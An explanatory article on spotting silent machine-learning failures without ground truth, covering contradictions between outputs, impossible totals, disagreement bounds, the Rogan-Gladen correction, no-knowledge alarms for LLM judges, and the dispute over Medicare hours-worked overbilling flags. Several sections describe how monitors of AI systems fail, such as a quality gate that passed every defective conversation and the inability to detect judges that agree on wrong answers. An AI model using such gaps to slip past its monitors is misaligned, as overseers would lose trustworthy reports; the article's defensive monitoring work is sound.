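# Detecting AI Failures in Production Logs from Contradictions and Impossible Totals

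## What is a silent failure, and what can a log reveal about it?

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Organisations use such models to approve loans, spot card fraud, read medical scans and copy figures from documents into databases. Before release, developers test a model on cases for which they already know the right answers. After release, or deployment, the model works on new cases, and usually nobody knows the right answers to those. People or other software act on the model's outputs, and the system keeps a record, called the production log, of what it received, produced and did.

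A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error and looks normal. Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a system is running, using measures such as error rates, response times and crashes, and a model can do well on all of these while its answers are wrong. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical case, described by one of 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and industry who took part in focus groups. A filter in that practitioner's team's data processing was throwing away a quarter of the data, and the team took a few months to notice.

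The definition also applies to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes an agent as failing silently when it misses its goal but produces no error or crash. The agent's last message may well be fluent and polite.

It is hard to know how common silent failures are, because undiscovered ones are never counted. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. Her cases come from court documents, regulatory filings and public postmortems. Because these failures grew large enough to become public, we can probably learn little from the percentage about everyday errors in a working system.

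### Why the right answers are missing

The obvious way to find a model's wrong outputs is to compare them with the correct answers, called the ground truth. A recorded correct answer for one case is a label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) groups labels by whether they arrive immediately, after a delay, or never.

In many fields, the true outcome is normally known only some time after a model makes its prediction. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites card fraud, which a bank confirms after a dispute, and loan default, which happens months after the decision to lend. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine.

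Other labels never arrive because acting on the model's prediction prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank that turns down an applicant does not find out whether she would have repaid. A hospital that treats a patient early because of a model's warning cannot observe whether he would have come back without the treatment. A delay unrelated to the model's decisions only makes a score out of date, but a score computed only on applicants the model accepted is biased, and waiting for more labels does not fix it. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed got around this by having the model make predictions for part of its traffic, not acting on them, and observing the outcomes. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or because the business risk was too high.

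Obtaining ground truth can also take labor. When a company uses a model to read invoices, the ground truth is printed on the page, but somebody has to read the page again, which is the work the company wanted the model to take over. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and counted 15 that report missing ground truth as an obstacle to monitoring.

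### One log, three kinds of evidence

A log can contain signs of error even without any labels. Here are three entries from an invented log for a company that uses a model to read its suppliers' invoices. VAT is value added tax, the European sales tax.

| Entry | File | Supplier | Net amount (€) | VAT rate | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1041.pdf | Brandt Stationers | 1,200.00 | 20% | 1,440.00 |
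| 2 | 1041.pdf | Brandt Stationers | 1,700.00 | 20% | 2,040.00 |
| 3 | 1187.pdf | Brandt Stationers | 800.00 | 5% | 840.00 |

Nothing crashed here, and each row adds up. A clerk who looked at any one of them would have no reason to stop.

Entries 1 and 2, however, come from the same file, which the supplier emailed twice. An invoice has one total, so €1,440 and €2,040 cannot both be right. This is a contradiction, meaning two or more outputs that cannot all be true. At least one reading is wrong, and the gap between the two sets a minimum for the size of the error. The contradiction does not show which reading is wrong, and both may be. The same reasoning works for self-driving cars. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) compares the vehicles that one model found in camera images with those that another found in data from a laser range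 sensor. Where the two models disagree about a vehicle, at least one of them is wrong.

An impossible aggregate is a total, count, rate or average, taken over many outputs, that no true state of the world could produce. For example, the log's line items for all the invoices the company paid last year might add up to €9.3 million, while its bank statements show that it spent €6.1 million that year on everything, including wages and rent. Each row may look plausible, and the error becomes visible only in the sum. Somebody then has to go back to the rows to find its source.

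In entries 1 and 3, the same supplier has charged 20% tax on one invoice and 5% on another. This is a weaker sign of failure called a cross-instance inconsistency, in which cases that should be treated alike, or in a known relation to each other, are not. Kang and colleagues built a general tool for such checks. The developer names an identifier and the attributes that should stay the same wherever it appears. In their television news example, the identifier is a presenter's name and the attributes are gender and hair colour. For the invoices, the identifier would be the supplier and the attribute would be the tax rate.

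A model's own confidence often does not reveal its mistakes. Some of the mistakes that Kang and colleagues' checks caught in traffic video had confidence scores at the 94th percentile of all the model's detections, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

Another common approach is to watch for changes in the input data. This can raise an alarm over a harmless shift, and in Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 card transactions, it missed the cases where the right answers changed while the inputs kept the same pattern. The checks described here test the outputs against a rule or against each other, so they can find an error even when the inputs haven't changed.

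### Hard constraints and soft expectations

The two tax rates differ from the two totals in what we can prove from them. Statisticians draw a similar distinction between the edit rules that national statistical offices have long used to check the forms businesses fill in. *The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) divides these rules into hard and soft ones. A hard constraint is a rule that correct outputs can never break, while a soft expectation is a pattern that they usually follow but may break.

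Scholtus gives two examples. Profit equals turnover minus costs by definition, so a form whose figures break this rule must contain an error. Profit is also rarely more than 60% of turnover, so a form that reports more is worth checking, but it may be correct because some firms are that profitable.

Invoices also have hard constraints. OpenPeppol, the association behind a widely used European format for electronic invoices, publishes the formulas. For example, the line amounts must add up to the stated sum, and the tax on each group of goods must equal the taxable amount times the rate. An invoice that breaks the first rule, *IBR-CO-10*, is flagged "fatal".

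"One supplier, one tax rate" is not on that list, and for good reason. As the European Commission's *EU VAT Derogations* (2025) explains, member states set a standard rate of at least 15% and may set reduced rates, usually no lower than 5%, for listed goods such as books and medicines. If Brandt Stationers sells paper and also books, entries 1 and 3 may both be correct. A single invoice can carry two rates. So the inconsistency is a reason to open the file, and no more than that. (It would be a hard constraint if the two invoices were for the same goods, in the same country and under the same tax rules.)

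Confusing hard and soft rules causes mistakes either way. Scholtus describes automatic systems that could handle only hard rules, so their operators either left the soft rules out and missed errors, or enforced them as hard rules and marked correct values as wrong. Some production teams use both kinds. In the focus groups of Leest and colleagues, a customer's age had to lie between 0 and 120. One team also knew that its model should answer "yes" in about 5% of cases, and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the model or the customer population. This second rule is soft because 20% may be correct if the customers really have changed.

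### Where a proven error may lie

When the figures in a log break a hard constraint, at least one of those figures or the constraint itself must be wrong. The model is only one possible source of the error.

The model may have produced the €9.3 million by misreading decimal commas, so that €12,50 went into the log as 1,250. Or it may have read every page correctly, and the error is in the log. A file that came in twice, like 1041.pdf, counts twice in the sum. Credit notes, which suppliers issue to cancel a charge, can also make the sum too high. In the OpenPeppol format, a credit note for €1,656.25 shows that amount with no minus sign, as an invoice would, and only the document type code (381 instead of 380) marks it as a credit. If the log keeps the amount but drops the code, the sum counts the credit as a charge.

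The units may also be wrong. An invoice in Hungarian forints, entered in a column read as euros, would inflate the total by a factor of several hundred. De Waal and colleagues list a similar error among the best known in business surveys, where firms report euros on a form that asks for thousands of euros. This error is easy to correct once somebody has recognised the pattern.

The rule itself may also be wrong. The €6.1 million may leave out a bank account that the finance team forgot. A rule that ages must lie between 0 and 100 will flag a customer who really is 101. A rule that line amounts must add up to the total will flag a model that faithfully copies a supplier's arithmetic mistake. In the camera and laser comparison, Kang and colleagues looked at 50 flagged cases by hand and found a model error in 98% of them, so neither model was at fault in the remaining case. Another of their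 checks flagged objects that appear in traffic video and vanish too quickly. All 50 flagged cases contained an error, but in 12% of them the model's output was fine and the error was in the step that decides which boxes in successive frames are the same object. The equivalent mistake in an invoice log would be to treat two different firms called Brandt as one.

A broken rule also does not show which number is wrong. When profit does not equal turnover minus costs, any of the three may be wrong. Statistical offices usually change as few values as possible until all the rules hold, sometimes giving more weight to the values they trust. This is a sensible way to repair data in bulk, but a weak basis for concluding that a model made the error.

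Passing a check proves even less. Entries 1 and 2 each pass their own arithmetic checks, but at least one of them is wrong. Software that reads invoices also has to allow for rounding. The system in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) accepts a sum when its two sides agree to within 0.5%, which allows an error of about €7 on a total of €1,440. It also requires tax rates to be between 0 and 1, so a rate of 95% would pass. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial tool got 94% of fields right on annotated invoices and passed 93% of its consistency checks. The pass rate can't substitute for the accuracy rate, because some errors, such as a misspelt supplier name, don't affect any sum.

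### How to score a check

Four measures describe how well a check works. Suppose the model misreads 50 of 1,000 invoices, and a check flags 40, of which 30 are misread.

- Recall is the share of real failures that the check flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 30 of 40, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the check flags, here 10 of 950, or about 1%, which sounds harmless but can swamp the true alarms when failures are rare.
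- AUROC applies to monitors that give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and is the chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success, so that 0.5 is guessing.

Precision is the easiest of these to measure in a live system, because somebody only has to review the flagged cases. Kang and colleagues measured a precision of 88% to 100% for their six checks this way. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the failures that the check did not flag, and finding those requires labeling a sample of the unflagged cases. A check can therefore have high precision while its recall is unknown.

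There is little published evidence from live systems. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

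## What can be proved about errors without knowing the right answers?

The two totals from 1041.pdf conflict, so at least one is wrong. Counting such conflicts across a whole log gives a minimum error rate without looking up any right answers.

### How disagreement sets a minimum error rate

A classifier is a model that puts each case into one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose two classifiers sort the same 1,000 invoices into goods and services and give different answers on 120 of them. If each invoice belongs in exactly one category, at least one classifier is wrong on each of those 120, so together they made at least 120 errors.

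In general, if the classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a fraction d of the same cases, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

Two numbers that add up to at least d can't both be smaller than d/2, so at least one of the classifiers is wrong on at least d/2 of the cases, here 60 invoices, or 6%.

The bound doesn't show which classifier that is. One may be perfect and the other wrong 120 times. Things may also be much worse than the minimum. For two categories, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give an exact formula for how often two classifiers agree, which rearranges to

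d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

where e₁₂ is the share of cases that both get wrong. If both are wrong on the same 400 invoices and each is wrong on 60 more, each has an error rate of 46%, and they still disagree on only 120. With three or more categories, two classifiers can be wrong in different ways on the same case, but the bound still holds because every disagreement still contains at least one error.

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, point out that two models with the same error rate can in principle disagree on any share of cases from zero to twice that rate. They also observed that two training runs of the same network usually disagree about as often as each makes errors. This observed pattern is useful for estimating an error rate, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular log.

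We can prove more if we make assumptions about the errors. Platanios and colleagues show that the agreement rates among three classifiers are enough to calculate each one's exact error rate, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes the others no more likely to be wrong on that case. For example, if every pair agrees on 82% of cases, each classifier is wrong on 10%. But models often make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement and lowers the calculated error rate. If all three always agreed, the calculated rate would be zero even if they were often wrong.

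A milder assumption gives a slightly higher minimum. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake consider models trained by the same method on separate random samples. If such a model gets a case wrong with probability e, two of them disagree on it with probability 2e(1 − e). Averaging over all cases, they find that the method's expected error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, where d is the expected share of cases on which two models disagree. When the models disagree on 32% of cases, this raises the minimum from 16% to 20%. The actual error rate can still be higher, since models from a method that always produces the same answer never disagree, however bad that answer is. When Madani and colleagues trained on randomly chosen examples, their estimate was too low on every data set, even though they used the training error instead whenever that was higher.

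The basic bound needs no allowance for chance when applied to the invoices in the log, because the 120 disagreements have already been counted. Chance matters if the company wants to apply the bound to next month's invoices. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run disagreement rate is about 10% to 14%, so if next month's invoices resemble these, we could say only that at least one classifier will err on about 5% or more of them.

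### One model, two wordings

A company with a single model can still use the bound by asking the same question twice in different words. Suppose it asks about each of 200 invoices, "Is this bill for goods or for services?" and then "Did the supplier sell us a product or do work for us?", and the answers conflict on 30 of them.

We can apply the proof by treating the two wordings as two classifiers with d = 15%. At least 30 of the 400 answers are therefore wrong, and under at least one wording the model errs on at least 15 of the 200 invoices, or 7.5%. With more wordings, the number of wrong answers on each invoice is at least the number outside the largest group of matching answers. If five wordings split three to two, at least two answers are wrong, because at most three can be right.

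The 7.5% figure could be misleading for two reasons. The company may use only the first wording in its real work, and all 30 errors may come from the second, which is perhaps clumsier. The two wordings may also have different right answers for some bills. A bill for a printer and its installation covers both goods and work, so a model could answer "goods" to one question and "work" to the other without making a clear mistake. An auditor should read some of the conflicting cases before reporting the 7.5% as a fact.

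### A share of positives that cannot be right

A log often has only one answer per case. Even then, a total in the log may be impossible given the model's error rates, if someone measured them before release.

Take a model that flags invoices as duplicates. Call a flagged invoice a positive, and let p be the true share of duplicates. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is another name for the false alarm rate. Then the share of all invoices that the model flags, q, should be

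q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

The first term counts the duplicates the model catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Since p lies between 0 and 1, q is a weighted average of the two rates and must lie between them. The model flags a share of invoices equal to the FPR when there are no duplicates and equal to the TPR when every invoice is a duplicate.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

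Now suppose the model had an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 90% in tests before release, and the live model flags 2% of invoices. The formula gives p = (0.02 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about −3.5%, which is impossible for a share of duplicates. Even if none of 10,000 invoices were duplicates, an FPR of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms, but the model flagged only 200 invoices in total.

Before calling this a proof, we have to allow for chance in both numbers. The live rate comes from a limited number of invoices, n, and the FPR from a limited number of non-duplicates in the test before release, r. The standard error of the gap between them, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

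√( q(1 − q)/n + FPR(1 − FPR)/r )

With 10,000 live invoices and only 100 test invoices, five of which the model wrongly flagged, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 1.4 times that, so chance could easily have produced it. With 2,000 test invoices and the same rates, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the gap is nearly six times the standard error, so chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. Collecting more live data would hardly have helped in the first case, because almost all the uncertainty came from the small test.

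What have we then learned? At least one of the inputs is wrong. Either the rates measured before release don't hold for the live invoices, or the log is incomplete. (The old test may also have been faulty, so that its rates were never right.) It does not follow that the model has become less accurate. Here are three stories that all produce a log in which 2% of invoices are flagged:

- The live invoices are easier than the test invoices. The FPR has dropped to 1%, the TPR is still 90%, and about 1.1% of invoices are duplicates. The model's overall error rate is about 1%, much better than the 5% or so that the old rates would give.
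- The model has almost stopped flagging. Its FPR is 1.5%, but its TPR has fallen to 10%, and about 5.9% of invoices are duplicates. It now misses nine out of ten.
- The model works as before, but flagged invoices go to a separate queue and about two thirds of them never reach the log.

The first is good news, the second is a serious failure, and the third is a record-keeping fault. Somebody has to check a sample of invoices and how they enter the log to find out which of the three it is.

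The bound is also easy to satisfy. Any flag rate between 5% and 90% fits some value of p, so a model could lose most of its ability to find duplicates while its flag rate stays within this range. Outside knowledge about p narrows the range. If the company is certain that no more than 1% of its invoices are duplicates, the model should flag between 5% and about 5.9%, and a live rate of 10% would also need an explanation. But if 1% is only the rate the finance team is used to, the narrower range is just a soft expectation.

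### The same sum in epidemiology

The formula for p comes from medicine, where a screening test also misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Epidemiologists call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study that compared the rapid test with a laboratory method, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the prevalence estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

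That standard error is larger than the estimate, mainly because the false positive rate (FPR) was estimated from 32 people. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the FPR would have been 6.25% and the estimated share of infected participants would have been about −1%. Slightly negative estimates are common when the validation study is small, and they don't mean that the test is broken.

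Edwards and colleagues explain estimates below 0 or above 1 in much the same way as we did for the invoices. The assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed share of positives, either because they were based on flawed knowledge or because the validation data don't apply to the people in the study. They also give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the estimate, which adds the uncertainty in the sensitivity to the two sources of chance above. This extra term is tiny when p is close to zero, so a test for whether the live rate has fallen below the FPR can omit it.

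Researchers apply the same correction to LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and accepts 30% of all live answers, so the corrected share of good answers is zero. Even with unlimited live data, estimating that share with a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points would require about 200 answers graded by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

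Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewer comments make a similar point, with a false positive rate of 3.2%, and sets the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the observed share is below that rate. This is sensible if the aim is a publishable estimate, but in monitoring it hides the warning that a negative value gives, because −3.5% and 0% would look the same on a dashboard. An operator should keep the uncorrected value and its standard error.

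*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate was supposed to fail bad conversations, but it failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With q = 0, the formula gives a defect share of zero if the gate's FPR is zero, and a negative share if the FPR is higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that never fails a conversation gives no information about the true share of defects.

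I would add a qualification, if someone has measured the gate's FPR.

A gate that wrongly fails 5% of sound conversations has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 in a row, so a run of 100 passes would be a sign that something is broken. The cause here was that the gate failed conversations only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the quality scores that an LLM judge was producing for the same conversations.

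### No-knowledge alarms

An overall error rate can hide a useless model. If 1% of invoices are duplicates, a model that never flags one is 99% accurate. An operator may therefore require a classifier to be right on more than half of the cases in each category. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, describes a "no-knowledge alarm" that can sometimes prove that a group of classifiers fails such a requirement. It works like this:

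1. Count how often each classifier gave each answer.
2. Assume a make-up for the unknown answer key, such as seven cases of category A and three of category B.
3. Find every scorecard, meaning the number of right answers in each category, that fits both the counts and the assumed key.
4. Check whether any of these scorecards meets the requirement for all the classifiers at once.
5. Repeat for every possible make-up of the key. If none of them allows a passing scorecard, raise the alarm.

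Suppose a classifier labels ten cases, answering A four times and B six times, and the answer key contains seven As. If only one of its B answers is right, the other five were given to cases that were really A. That leaves two A cases that it could have correctly answered A, so a scorecard with one correct B and three correct As is impossible. There are 286 conceivable scorecards for ten cases and two categories, and the classifier's answer counts alone reduce them to 35.

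All the rules are sums and inequalities over whole numbers. Together they form a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can either solve or prove has no solution.

The alarm worked in an earlier test, reported in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024). Three language models graded 281 answers that a fourth had given to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. With counts that far apart, the two models could not both have been right on more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones.

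Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so if it caught more than half of the incorrect answers, there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo passed only 47 answers, so if it passed more than half of the correct ones, there were fewer than 94 of those. If both were true, there would be fewer than 148 answers in total, but there were 281. So at least one of the two graders caught no more than half of the incorrect answers (Mistral Large) or passed no more than half of the correct ones (GPT-4 Turbo).

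The answer key shows that both Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo had failed the requirement. Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo passed 21 of 44 correct ones. The third grader, Claude Haiku, met the requirement, but when the researchers paired Mistral Large with Claude Haiku, the alarm did not go off. It goes off only when the graders' counts differ widely, so it can easily miss a bad grader.

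### The MT-Bench test and its 46% threshold

Corrada-Emmanuel's later example uses MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers and picks the first, the second or a tie. He looked at how two graders, GPT-4 and the team that built the benchmark, judged 25 comparisons. The team picked the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 picked the first 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times.

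An answer key can divide 25 cases among three categories in 351 ways. Some of these rule out good grading. For example, if the key contained eight ties, GPT-4 could have got at most three of them right, or 37.5%. Corrada-Emmanuel checked all 351 and reports that the alarm would fire for any required accuracy above 46% in every category.

The published counts don't support that figure. Consider a key in which the first answer is better 6 times, the second is better 15 times, and 4 cases are ties:

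| Right verdict | Cases in the key | Most the team can get right | Most GPT-4 can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| Second answer | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

Each grader can reach all three of its maximums at once, so both could be right on at least two thirds of the cases in every category. An alarm set at 46% or 50% should therefore not fire, and only a requirement above two thirds should trigger it. For both graders to exceed two thirds in every category, the answer key could have at most 5, 14 and 4 cases in the three categories. Those add up to 23, which leaves two of the 25 comparisons without a category.

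The lower threshold still fails when we look at the individual comparisons. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), a shorter version of the work, reports that the graders agreed on 16 of the 25 comparisons and disagreed on nine. We can build the key in the table by accepting all 16 shared verdicts, then using the team's verdict on three of the disagreements and GPT-4's on the other six.

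GPT-4 did fall below 50% when measured against the majority votes of human experts, and it got only about 14% of the ties right. The conclusion drawn from an alarm at 50% would therefore have been true here, but the evidence for it comes from the human votes. The simpler disagreement bound does hold for these data. The two graders conflicted on nine of 25 comparisons, so they made at least nine errors between them, and at least one of them made five or more.

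### Does the alarm ever fire falsely?

The shorter paper claims that the alarm detects failing judges "with no false positives". Leaving aside the mistaken threshold, the logic supports this only if each case has one right answer that is the same for every judge. This is clearly true of the arithmetic problems, but much less clear for MT-Bench, where human experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If two people prefer different answers because one values brevity and the other values detail, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Enough of these disagreements could set off the alarm even when both judges are reasonable.

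Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this. He writes that the alarm establishes that no answer key would let all the judges meet the requirement, and that one possible reason is that the test has no answer key. He also suggests treating a proposed key as one more judge. If the alarm does not fire for two judges but does when the key is added, the key may be the one that is wrong.

Two models in a production log may also disagree because the facts changed between runs. If one checks an invoice on Monday and the other on Friday, after the due date has passed, they may disagree about whether it is overdue and both be right. Before using the alarm or the disagreement bound, an operator has to make sure that the models answered the same question about the same facts.

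The alarm can also miss a disagreement that is obvious in the individual cases. Suppose two judges each choose the first answer ten times and call ten ties, but each calls a tie wherever the other chooses the first answer. Their totals are identical, so an alarm that uses only totals does not go off. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stricter version that also counts each pair of verdicts and would catch this. The disagreement bound catches it too, because the judges conflict on all twenty comparisons and at least one of them must be wrong on at least ten.

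No version can detect an error when the judges all give the same wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel concedes that logical consistency "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect". If both models in the first example had put all 1,000 invoices in the same wrong categories, they would never have disagreed, and the proven minimum error would have been zero.

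## How do fraud examiners use impossible totals, and when are they misled?

Two models that make the same mistake never contradict each other, but their outputs may still add up to an impossible total. Fraud examiners look for such totals in medical bills. They rarely know what took place between a doctor and a patient, and each bill may look ordinary on its own, but they can check whether the hours a doctor billed for one week add up to more than the 168 hours in a week.

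### Turning doctors' bills into hours

Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, applied this idea to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Doctors who bill Medicare enter a code for each service, and many codes have a typical length. These were the codes for a new patient's office visit in 2012:

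| Code | Typical time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 99201 | 10 minutes | $31.09 |
| 99202 | 20 minutes | $53.54 |
| 99203 | 30 minutes | $77.47 |
| 99204 | 45 minutes | $118.18 |
| 99205 | 60 minutes | $145.81 |

A doctor can overcharge by billing a higher code than the visit justifies or by billing for visits that never happened. Either way, the bills imply extra working time. For example, a doctor who bills 20 visits a day under code 99205 has claimed 100 hours of work in a five-day week.

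Many other codes have no stated time. For these, Fang and Gong used the work units that Medicare assigns to every service, which mainly reflect how long it takes. They worked out the minutes per unit from the codes with known times, then multiplied. The 60-minute visit above has 3.17 units, or about 19 minutes per unit, so at that rate a service with 2 units would take 38 minutes. (The real calculation averaged over many codes and allowed for differences between types of service.) They then calculated each doctor's hours for the year:

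hours worked = sum over all services of (time per service × number billed)

Dividing by 51 working weeks gives the weekly figure.

Fang and Gong tried not to overestimate doctors' hours. When they had several estimates of how long a service took, they used the shortest, and they counted no time for a quarter of the codes. Their data covered only patients in traditional Medicare, who on average account for less than 31% of a physician's services. A doctor who reached 100 hours on these patients would usually have seen other patients too.

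The sample contained 623,959 physicians, Fang and Gong's term for all individual providers, including optometrists and some nurses. Of these, 2,292 billed for more than 100 hours a week in 2012, and 2,120 did so in 2013. That is less than 0.4% of the sample, but almost 3% of those who billed for at least 20 hours a week. In 2012, 615 of them billed for more than 168 hours a week.

The 100-hour line is a soft expectation, and a generous one, since Fang and Gong note in their 2016 working paper that no physician in a national survey spent more than 50 hours a week on Medicare patients. The 168-hour line is a hard constraint on hours actually worked, but the bills list only codes and counts, which Fang and Gong multiplied by typical times to estimate hours. A total of 200 hours could therefore mean that the bills are false, that the doctor works much faster than the typical time, or that the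 count does not mean what it seems to mean.

### Ninety days or ninety operations

The counts were a serious problem. Matsumoto, in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked: Comment* (2020), gives the example of cataract surgery. Medicare's code for it covers the operation and 90 days of follow-up care. Often one doctor operates and another provides the follow-up. The second doctor bills the same code with a marker for follow-up only.

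The bill also has a field for the number of services, and some doctors enter the number of days there. The public data that Fang and Gong used add up this field and leave out the marker. A doctor who looked after one patient for 90 days therefore appeared to have performed 90 cataract operations. In Medicare's work units, 1.7 units of follow-up were counted as 766.8 units of surgery, about 450 times the correct amount.

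Medicare treats the quantity for such surgery as one, whatever number doctors enter, so these doctors were not being paid for 90 operations. In a sample of follow-up bills for the most common cataract code, the flagged doctors entered an average of 39 services per bill and received about $56, while unflagged doctors with at least 20 hours a week entered about 10 and received about $51.

Matsumoto also looked at 199 flagged doctors who billed for one of three common eye procedures and whose flags had disappeared when he used more detailed data. In the public data, they averaged 2,738 services for about 70 patients each, which would mean roughly 39 eye operations per patient. People have two eyes, so this total is impossible too, and it suggests much more clearly than the working hours do that the service count is the problem. When Matsumoto counted at most one of these procedures per patient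 per day, only five of the 199 doctors were still above 100 hours a week.

He also found other sources of overcounting. If several doctors took part in one operation, each got credit for all of its time. If a doctor did two procedures in the same session, preparation time counted twice. The times themselves were also partly wrong. Fang and Gong believed that researchers had measured some of them on site, but the report they used came out before those measurements were available. It listed older estimates from surveys of physicians, who have a reason to report long times because Medicare pays more for longer work.

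To measure the combined effect, Matsumoto took the detailed 2013 bills for a random 5% of Medicare patients and scaled up each doctor's hours. This gave him a slightly different starting point from the original 2,120. The table shows how many doctors exceeded 100 hours a week:

| | Original counts | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original times | 2,614 | 1,514 |
| Corrected times | 1,903 | 975 |

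Together, the corrections removed 63% of all the flags and 55% of those on doctors whom Fang and Gong had originally flagged. The number of totals above 168 hours fell 80%, from 748 to 150, so the most extreme totals were the least reliable evidence against the doctors.

### What Fang and Gong replied

Fang and Gong responded in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked: Reply* (2020), accepting that there had been data and coding errors. In the reply's online appendix, they corrected the times, and the number of doctors above 100 hours fell by about 20%, to 1,845 in 2012 and 1,683 in 2013. Their other findings, such as that flagged doctors tended to work in smaller practices, stayed much the same. However, the number of pathologists flagged for 2012 fell from 71 to one, because almost every pathology code now had an estimated time of zero.

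Fang and Gong also acknowledged the overcounting, but argued that Matsumoto's 5% sample measured it poorly. A doctor whose true total is 100 hours may or may not be flagged, depending on which patients are in the sample. Of the 2,614 doctors flagged in his data before any correction, 743 had not been flagged in theirs. He had also used payments to scale up the hours, but payments cover office costs and insurance as well as work, and the share that goes to work differs between services. Matsumoto argues that sampling noise makes his estimate of the fall too small, but Fang and Gong dispute the simulation behind this claim.

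The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but the cataract problem doesn't depend on the 5% sample, because Matsumoto's recalculation for the 199 doctors used the same public data as the original study. In the reply that gives the 20% figure, Fang and Gong address only part of his criticism, since they corrected the times but not the counts. The time correction raised optometrists' share of the flagged doctors in 2012 from 25% to 31%, though they were less than 3% of the doctors being compared. Optometrists don't perform cataract surgery but often provide the follow-up, so the counting problem probably explains many of their flags.

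Fang and Gong's best argument is that regulators have the full bills, including the markers, so they could avoid the mistake. Matsumoto agrees that a corrected version could be useful for some specialties. But for many of the codes that the remaining flagged doctors bill most, the records don't show how much of the work the billing doctor did. Neither side compared the flags with audits of the same doctors, so the method's precision is still unknown.

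### The same trap in Medicaid data

An impossible total may result from the unit used for counting rather than from fraud by the person who sent the bill. This happened again in February 2026, when the US government published billing data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Before You Cry 'Fraud'*, by Guyer, Herring and Nolan, describes how amateur investigators used the data to make "confident but often inaccurate accusations" of fraud, waste and abuse.

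One code in the data is for personal care, such as help with washing and dressing at home. KFF's *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don’t Tell Us* (2026) explains that it covers services lasting anywhere from 15 minutes to a whole day. LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people, adds that some states bill the code in 15-minute units and others in 24-hour units. Thirty-two units would therefore be an eight-hour shift in some states and 32 days of continuous care in others.

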